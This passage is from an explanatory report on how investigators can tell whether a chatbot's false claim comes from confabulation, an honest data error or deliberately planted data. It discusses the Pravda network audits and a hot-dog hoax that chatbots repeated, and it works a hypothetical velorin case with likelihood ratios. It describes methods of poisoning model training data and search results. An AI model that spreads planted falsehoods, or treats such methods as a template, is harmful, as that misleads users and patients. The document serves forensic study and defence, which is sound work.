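The best-known dispute over planted data concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that repost pro-Russian material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model whose developers filtered out these sites, reports that a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024 and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year.

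There is good evidence that the Pravda network is coordinated. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reports in *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) that new domains appeared before the European and Georgian elections of 2024. It also linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

It is less certain that the operators were aiming at language models. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, inferred this from how awkward the sites are to use, arguing in an extract in *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* (Xanni, 2025) that their intended audience is probably automated. The Decoder put traffic to one of the sites at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. But little-read sites could also influence search rankings or let a contractor charge by the article.

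*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time. The article also quotes John Mark Dougan, a propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that pushing such stories could "change worldwide AI". The quotation shows that propagandists had the idea of influencing AI this way, but not that the network's operators were acting on it.

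Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different results in April 2025. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeated each question from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, and none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. They concluded that the chatbots were filling "data voids", topics with little reliable coverage, and had not been manipulated. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

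Alyukov and colleagues' explanation of the citations is convincing, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A data void, where nobody else has covered a topic, explains why a chatbot used a page but not why someone published it. Someone trying to influence chatbots would succeed mostly on such topics, so we would expect citations on obscure subjects with or without manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the topic, which is some evidence against deliberate targeting of gaps. But publishing millions of articles would fill many gaps even without targeting them.

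Three later audits help explain why the figures differ so much. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports on a study by the think tank Demos, which used claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) is limited to topics with little or no mainstream coverage. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro generated 6,000 questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

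| Audit | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 15 false stories | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 answers | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, via InternetUA, July 2026 | 3,000 answers | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 answers | About 70% repeated the claim, and 20% (Claude) or 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |
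| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% matched propaganda, even on questions drawn from it |

The audits also counted different things. If an answer attributed a claim to Russia's defence ministry and questioned it, GDI would count the answer as repeating the claim, but Alyukov and colleagues would not count it as supporting the claim. Greene and Shapiro's audit is by far the largest and probably the best guide to what users normally see. GDI's audit shows how much worse chatbots can do when few reliable sources exist.

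### Whether training or live search carried the claims

Most of the evidence suggests that false claims reach users through live search. In GDI's audit, Mistral Large stated as fact that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye "as of August 2026". Russian state media had first made the claim in July, which left little time for it to reach users through training. The model was asked eight times, and its answers ranged from full agreement to finding no evidence. An investigator who looked only at that variation might have mistaken the claim for a confabulation.

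Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Some commentary, including the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, nevertheless treated their audit as evidence about training. Training was an unlikely route at the time, at least through Common Crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024, four months before the audit was published. A year later it held about 40,000, so newer models could have trained on many more of the site's articles.

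DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from those pages, because it used Llama 3.1 405B, an open model whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. But when given the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model could complete the article almost word for word. That article appeared at least 17 times in Common Crawl. DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, possibly because Meta had filtered them out.

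The RT result shows that a model can pick up propaganda from its training data. It is weak evidence of poisoned data, because RT published the article only weeks after ChatGPT's release and was probably writing for human readers.

Blocking known propaganda sites partly tests whether a model picked up false claims through search. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers drawing on them fell from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers agreed with the claims as before. The sample was small, and the model could have found the same claims elsewhere. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) checked 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist missed most pages supporting Russian propaganda, partly because mainstream sites carried it too.

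### Hoaxes, protests, marketing and state media

In ambiguous cases, the investigator should ask separately whether the author knew the claim was false and whether the author wanted to influence a model.

For bixonimania, the answer to both questions is yes, although its inventor meant to expose a weakness, not to harm patients. The same is true of a technology journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship and named himself the best competitor. Schneier quotes his account in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Chatbots repeated the story in less than 24 hours, which suggests that they found it through live search rather than training data, despite the post's title.

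Some people damage training data in protest against companies that use their work without permission. The tool Nightshade alters pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong associations. Some website owners send AI crawlers generated nonsense while showing human visitors the normal page. An investigator can detect this by comparing the archived crawl with what a browser shows. Protesters often announce what they are doing, and most have no reason to single out one drug.

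Marketing is harder to classify because a company may believe its own false claim. If a competitor's staff believed that velorin is dangerous and wrote pages for chatbots to learn from, the pages would be poisoned data by the definition used here, even though the falsehood was an honest mistake. The investigator should report both facts rather than choose one label.

Graf and colleagues found that text favouring one company in a pair, such as Pfizer and Moderna, could change the preferences of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on clean data, the larger models kept less than 15% of the effect. Companies may also try to influence human readers and affect models by accident. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) describes a firm that paid an editor to change clients' pages. Wikipedia is a common source of training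 data, but the payment alone doesn't show that anyone meant to influence chatbots.

State media raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on news scripted by the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese state-controlled news on similar topics and dates had a smaller effect. The government meant to influence readers, but Waight and colleagues believe its influence on models has so far been unintentional. They compare the mechanism to data poisoning that "does not necessarily require intent".

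### What developers record and disclose

Common Crawl's index lists each page's address, the time of capture and a hash, and many open datasets keep at least the address. A developer can also keep the original files, its filter settings and the order of training. Together, these records would let an investigator trace a sentence to a particular version of a page.

A dataset's source records may point to the wrong author. When software extracts text from a web page, a stranger's comment can end up in the same document as the article above it. The dataset then records the website's address but not the commenter's account. Only the website or its comment service may have a record of who posted the comment, and it may have deleted that record long before anyone questions the chatbot's statement.

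The law requires developers to disclose much less about their training data than an investigator needs. The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. The official template asks for the main public datasets and, from most companies, the top 10% of scraped domains by volume of content. A small site with forty hoax pages would probably fall below that cut-off. Developers must also document where their data came from and how they filtered it, but they have to give this to regulators on request, not to the public. California's AB 2013 requires a public summary of the datasets used to develop a generative model, including their sources and when they were collected.

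Neither law requires developers to publish the address, capture date and hash of every page. With that information, outsiders could at least check whether the forty velorin pages were in the data and compare each version with archived copies.

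## Weigh the findings together in a worked case

An investigator may now have a stable false answer, pages in the training data that match it, and a record of when those pages appeared. Forensic scientists also have to combine findings of different strengths, such as fibres and footprints. They measure the strength of each finding with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if explanation A is true divided by its probability if explanation B is true.

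The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives the example of fibres that provide 50 times more support for an activity having taken place in the living room than in the bedroom. This means that the fibres are 50 times as probable if the activity happened in the living room, not that the living room is 50 times as likely. Other evidence, such as a witness, might favour the bedroom. Confusing these two statements is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

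In many courts, experts report the ratio in words. SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis, credits Ian Evett with suggesting a verbal scale from "limited" to "very strong" support in 1987. The scale below is from the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for the criminal justice system in England and Wales.

| Likelihood ratio | How much more probable the findings are under A than under B |
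|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | No more probable |
| 3 to 10 | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Very much more probable |

The guidance lets an expert report a precise number only if it comes from good data. With limited data, the expert gives an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times". An expert who relies on experience alone says so and uses only the words, which nobody should convert back into a number.

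### The velorin case in numbers

The probabilities in this case are illustrative. The investigator has ruled out web search and starts with a 70% chance that the liver claim is a confabulation, a 25% chance that it came from a benign data error and a 5% chance that it came from poisoned data. "Confabulation" here includes a default guess that the model would have made even without the matching pages.

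The first finding is that the chatbot gives the same false answer under every wording. Suppose this happens with 20% of confabulations and 90% of falsehoods learned from text, whether or not someone planted them. The investigator multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood:

- confabulation: 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.140
- benign data error: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225
- poisoned data: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.

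These add up to 0.41, and dividing each by 0.41 gives 34%, 55% and 11%. The investigator then repeats the calculation for each new finding, starting from the latest percentages.

| Finding, with illustrative likelihoods in the same order as the columns | Confabulation | Benign data error | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| The answer is stable (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) | 34% | 55% | 11% |
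| The claim is in the corpus (0.1, 0.8, 0.8) | 6% | 78% | 16% |
| Forty near-identical pages appeared on new sites in one week (0.01, 0.01, 0.5) | 1% | 9% | 90% |

The first two findings make confabulation much less likely. That alone raises the probability of poisoned data from 5% to 16%. A benign error is still five times as likely as poisoned data, because each finding is equally probable under those two causes.

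The history of the pages is 50 times as probable if someone planted the claim as it is if the error was benign (0.5/0.01), so odds of 5 to 1 in favour of a benign error become 10 to 1 in favour of poisoned data.

### How much the result depends on the inputs

The final 90% looks precise, but nobody has measured the numbers behind it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative change | Confabulation | Benign data error | Poisoned data |
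|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Poisoned data starts at 1% and benign errors at 29% | 2% | 36% | 62% |
| Poisoned data starts at 0.1% and benign errors at 29.9% | 5% | 81% | 14% |
| A benign error produces such a cluster of pages 10% of the time, not 1% | Under 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of confabulations are stable, not 20% | 2% | 9% | 89% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability of poisoned data. 5% might be reasonable for a false statement about a drug whose maker has an aggressive competitor, but it is probably far too high for an ordinary false statement.

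The result also depends on how often an honest mistake produces a cluster of new pages. One company might run forty automated health sites that all copy the same badly scanned handbook. If such networks are common, the cluster is much weaker evidence of an attack. The investigator could estimate this rate by checking how often known honest mistakes about other drugs spread this way.

The calculation also leaves out a hoax written to frighten patients, not to influence language models, which could produce the same cluster of pages. If the original 5% consisted of 4% for such a hoax and 1% for poisoned data, the final 90% would split into about 72% and 18%, because the cluster is equally probable under both. Only other evidence, such as a written plan, could change that ratio.

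### Findings that overlap

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if each one takes account of the findings already counted:

P(first and second finding | cause) = P(first | cause) × P(second | cause and first).

In the velorin case, a stable default guess is likely to be a common kind of claim, which is more likely to appear in the corpus by chance. Once the investigator knows that the answer is stable, the chance of finding a match if the model confabulated might therefore be 0.3 instead of 0.1. The probability of confabulation after the corpus search would then be 16% instead of 6%.

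Counting the same evidence repeatedly does much more damage. Suppose an investigator asks the question in five wordings and treats each stable result as a separate finding with a ratio of 4.5 (0.9/0.2). The combined ratio would be 4.5⁵, or about 1,845, and the chance that the claim came from the training data would rise from 30% to 99.9%. If the five results reflect the same tendency in the model, the ratio is still 4.5 and the chance is only 66%. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this mistake "double-counting".

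A keyword search, an influence score and a comparison of internal representations may all pick out the same page because it contains the word "velorin". In that case, their results count as one finding. The worked case likewise treats the similar text, new sites and shared week as one finding, because a single automated network would produce all three.

### Searching until something matches

A suspicious page is weaker evidence if the investigator looked through many pages to find it. Suppose 1% of innocent groups of pages look like a coordinated campaign. If the investigator checks only the group that makes the liver claim, a suspicious result is informative. If the investigator checks 200 groups about velorin, tasocept and their manufacturers, the chance that at least one innocent group looks suspicious is

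1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Finding one would then hardly change the odds. For the same reason, most flags are false when an investigator screens thousands of documents to see which were in the training data.

The investigator can reduce the risk by writing down the search terms and the signs of coordination before searching, and by reporting how many groups they checked. The Forensic Science Regulator also tells experts to assign the probability of each possible result before the examination. An investigator who has already seen forty matching pages may struggle to judge fairly how surprising they are.

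### Error rates from the laboratory

Suppose a detector flags 95% of planted pages and 1% of ordinary pages in a laboratory test, making a planted page 95 times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary one. If a benign error were five times as likely as poisoned data before the flag, a flag would appear to raise the chance of poisoned data from 17% to 95%.

But the alternative in this case is a benign error that makes the same false claim. If the detector flags 80% of such errors, the ratio is only about 1.2, and the chance rises to 19%. Real attackers may also be more careful than researchers, which would lower the 95%.

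Under the guidance, proficiency tests for experts should have known answers and be representative of their actual work. By that standard, an investigator shouldn't use the laboratory ratio to decide between an honest mistake and an attack.

### What each investigator could defend

How much of this evidence an investigator can gather depends on access. The ratios below are again illustrative.

**An outsider who can only ask questions** has just the stable answer as evidence, and so reaches 34%, 55% and 11%. Even this result is fragile, because if 60% of confabulations were stable, confabulation would still be the most likely cause, at 61%. The ratio of 4.5 falls in the second band of the scale, so the outsider could write: "The chatbot's stable answers are slightly more probable if it learned the claim from training text than if it made the claim up."

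**A holder of the weights** can also compare the chatbot with its base model, if both are available. Suppose the base model already favours liver failure for velorin and tasocept but not for the invented control pairs. Given a stable answer, let the likelihood of this result be 0.2 under confabulation and 0.7 under each of the other causes. The chances become about 13%, 73% and 15%, and the combined ratio for learning over confabulation is about 16. The holder could write, "The stable answers and the base model's preference are more probable if the model learned the claim from training text than if it made the claim up."

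Neither of them has evidence of intent from these tests. They could research the forty pages online, but without the training data they couldn't show that the model was trained on those pages.

**The developer** can search the data, trace the pages and retrain the model without them. Suppose the false warning appears in 90% of answers, and that removing the forty pages cuts this to 10%, while removing forty control pages leaves it at 90%. If repeated runs agree, confabulation is no longer a serious explanation, but poisoned data is still only ten times as likely as an honest error. The developer could write: "Removing the forty pages made the false warning much less frequent. Their shared text and dates are more likely if someone ran a campaign against velorin than if an honest mistake spread."

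The developer uses the word "campaign" because the evidence doesn't show whether the target was patients or language models. The Forensic Science Regulator similarly distinguishes what someone did, which an expert can often address, from criminal liability, which the court decides. Experts should not try to settle questions such as whether someone was dishonest.

None of the three sentences gives the probability that a given cause is the right one. A developer deciding whether to delete the pages needs that probability and can use the full calculation, as long as its starting assumptions are stated. An expert reporting to a court should give the strength of the findings and leave the court to combine them with the other evidence.

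Small changes of wording also matter. Changing "the search found no page making the claim" to "the training data contains no such page" turns a fact into a conclusion that may be wrong. Describing the findings as "consistent with poisoning" tells readers very little, because they may also be consistent with an honest mistake.

### What incident reports must say about the cause

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. A false statement qualifies only if it contributes to serious harm, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a violation of fundamental rights. If the pharmacist withheld velorin because of the chatbot's answer and the patient became seriously ill, the company might have to report the incident.

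This duty has applied since August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can meet the duty by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which requires a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. The code does not specifically require companies to determine whether training data was responsible or whether someone planted that data.

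The root cause analysis doesn't have to be in the first report, which is due within 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. The company then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Because "resolved" means the company has taken corrective measures, the final report could be due before a retraining test is finished. If a company lacks some of the required information, it must record that in the report, so it doesn't need to guess.

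Article 73 of the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in medical devices. The provider must report once it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would help preserve the evidence if a provider wanted to retrain a faulty chatbot immediately.

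Article 73 has little practical effect yet. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but under *Article 113* of the amended Act, the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of their providers' duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. On the Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), providers give the "likely causality" at first and possible root causes in the final report. According to the form, submitting it is not a conclusion that the system caused the incident.

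California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less detail about causes. A developer of a frontier model must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, giving the date, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, but the report does not have to give a root cause. A California Assembly analysis of the bill defines the catastrophic risks the bill addresses as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so harm to one patient from the velorin answer would probably not be covered. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, but EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.
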